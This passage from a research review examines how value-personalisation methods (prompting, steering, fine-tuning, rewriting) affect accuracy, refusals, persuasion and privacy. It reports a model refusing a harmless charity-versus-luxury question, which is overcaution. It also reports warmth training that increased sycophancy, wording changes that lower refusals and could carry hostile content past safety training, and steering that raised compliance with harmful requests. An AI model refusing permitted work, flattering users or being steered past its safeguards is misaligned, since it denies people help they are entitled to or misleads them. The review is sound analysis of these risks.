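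Fine-tuning a model to change its tone can make it less accurate, even when the training examples preserve the facts. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) instructed a model to rewrite existing answers in a warmer tone while keeping every factual detail and adding as little as possible. They then fine-tuned other models on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned models made more errors on TruthfulQA, on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and on the medical questions in MedQA, and they became more sycophantic.

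Arora and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their data, which other researchers had built to improve performance on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions. But they had reversed the original preference in more than half of the empathy pairs (35,352 of 66,509), which weakens this explanation a little. A simpler possibility is that the warmth training changed its models more.

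The character training by Maiya and colleagues, which lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score, falls between these results. Fine-tuning for values can do little harm to a model's factual accuracy, reasoning and other behaviour, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that it will.

### Benchmarks for the other methods

*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured MMLU accuracy before and after activation steering on Llama 3.1 8B. The steering targeted the level of toxicity in answers that people had preferred in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, rather than a Schwartz value. Accuracy was 67.4% at a steering strength of 0.6 and 66.8% without steering, a difference well within the noise.

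The steering was mild, though. It reduced the average distance from the preferred toxicity from 0.021 to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Diaconescu did not run MMLU at strengths of 1 or more, where the text deteriorated quickly. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model, was 7.7 without steering, 41 at a strength of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, where the model repeated itself in loops.

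The thesis attributes the collapse to accumulating errors, because each new token depends on earlier ones that the model also generated under steering. A multiple-choice question needs only one letter, so MMLU may miss damage that would show in a page of career advice. Conversely, ConVA without its gate produced fluent advice but did little better than guessing on MMLU. Evaluating a steered model would therefore require checking both benchmark scores and long answers.

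None of the comparisons covered here gives general benchmark scores with and without an ordinary value prompt. The nearest evidence is from Dong and colleagues, who found that amplifying a system prompt made their models worse at mathematics, but their baseline already included a custom prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that their interventions lowered the logic scores of the answers, but this doesn't show whether the models also lost knowledge.

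A rewriter can't lower the first model's benchmark scores, so the relevant test is whether the final text is still correct. *VISA*'s consistency score only partly measures this, because a rewriter scores well for copying a factual mistake and loses points for correcting it. A better test, which *VISA* doesn't report, would pass correct answers to factual questions through the rewriter and count how many came out wrong.

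### Requested values that lead to refusals

Some requests for a value profile conflict with a model's safety training. In their prompting experiment, Kim and colleagues counted refusals with the classifier from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Models fairly rarely refused when the prompt asked them to support a value. They refused more often as the request grew more negative, and most often when it asked for a profile that "strongly rejects" the value. Claude 4 Sonnet and gpt-oss-20b refused comparatively often, and Grok-4 was among the models that refused least.

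The models differed most on benevolence and universalism, the two values concerned with other people's welfare. Claude's refusal rates on these were more than 20% above those of other models, while Phi-4's were among the lowest. Both models count as weakly steerable, but a user can tell from Claude's refusal that it hasn't applied the profile, and could mistake Phi-4's compromise for an answer that had.

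Claude's stated reason for refusing the role was that playing it could normalise harmful attitudes towards loved ones. But the question was whether to give money to charity or spend it on a luxury, and both choices are legal and common. So the objection was to the person described in the prompt, not to anything the answer would help someone do.

Someone with a negative questionnaire score for universalism may still care about strangers. If a developer translates that score into "strongly rejects the welfare of others", which is harsher than most real profiles, the model may refuse to advise an ordinary person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh label the lowest scores "Much lower priority", which is closer to what the questionnaire measured.

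Changing only the wording of a prompt can change whether a model refuses. For eight of the ten models (all but gpt-oss and Phi-4), refusals generally fell when the prompt contained sample texts instead of an explicit statement of the value. This could help users with unusual but harmless priorities, but also people who want to get hostile content past the safety training.

A more sensible boundary would depend on the action. The profile could determine which acceptable option the model recommends, such as resigning or staying, while the safety rules determine what it will help with at all. A person who values power could then get frank advice on winning a promotion but no help with blackmailing a rival. Prompting makes this separation fairly easy to attempt, because the safety rules can stay in a separate instruction. It is harder with steering, since Han and colleagues found that part of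 a prompted value direction also made models comply with harmful requests. They recommend safeguards and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, before anyone deploys such methods.

### Persuasion and stored profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh think advice that fits a person's values is also likely to persuade that person more, though they did not test this. They warn that someone who wants to influence a user could exploit the same profile that produces helpful advice. The studies that Arora and colleagues cite are about related questions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model affected users' views, and Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more confident. Neither result shows that matching a reader's values adds to the effect.

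Readers in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study hardly noticed the change in the targeted values, so the top-k prompt may add little persuasive force. But it may also influence readers without their noticing. An experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same recommendation, randomly varying whether the reasons match the reader's top values, and measuring how much opinions change.

How much this matters depends on who chooses the recommendation. If the woman's profile helps determine whether the model advises her to resign, a convincing answer is more or less what she wanted. If her employer provides the assistant and it always recommends staying, her profile only determines which reasons will persuade her. A rewriter that must keep the core advice, like *VISA*'s, is well suited to the employer's use.

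Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that no change to the method can remove this risk, because personalisation can't be separated from its potential to persuade. They propose safeguards at deployment, such as telling users when a system has tailored content to their values. That would make the woman more cautious, but she still wouldn't know what the answer left out. Kim and colleagues prohibit using their framework and data for surveillance or political manipulation, but this only works if people obey.

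The system also needs the profile whenever it personalises an answer, so someone has to store it or infer it each time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard value profiles as sensitive personal data and call for informed consent that users can withdraw. They kept their participants' raw profiles private because the original consent terms did not allow publication.

Consent is fairly simple when a person fills in a questionnaire, but much harder to enforce when a company infers the profile from behaviour, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh mention as a possibility. Kim and colleagues prompt a model to infer a user's values from three short sample texts, and most people who use a chatbot regularly have given its vendor far more text than that.

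The choice of method affects who sees the profile. A full-profile prompt sends all 19 priorities to whoever runs the model. A top-k prompt sends at most four values for each question, although a vendor that kept the prompts could work out much of the rest over time. A small rewriter could run on the user's computer, so the company running the model that writes the original answer would receive her question about leaving her job but not her profile.
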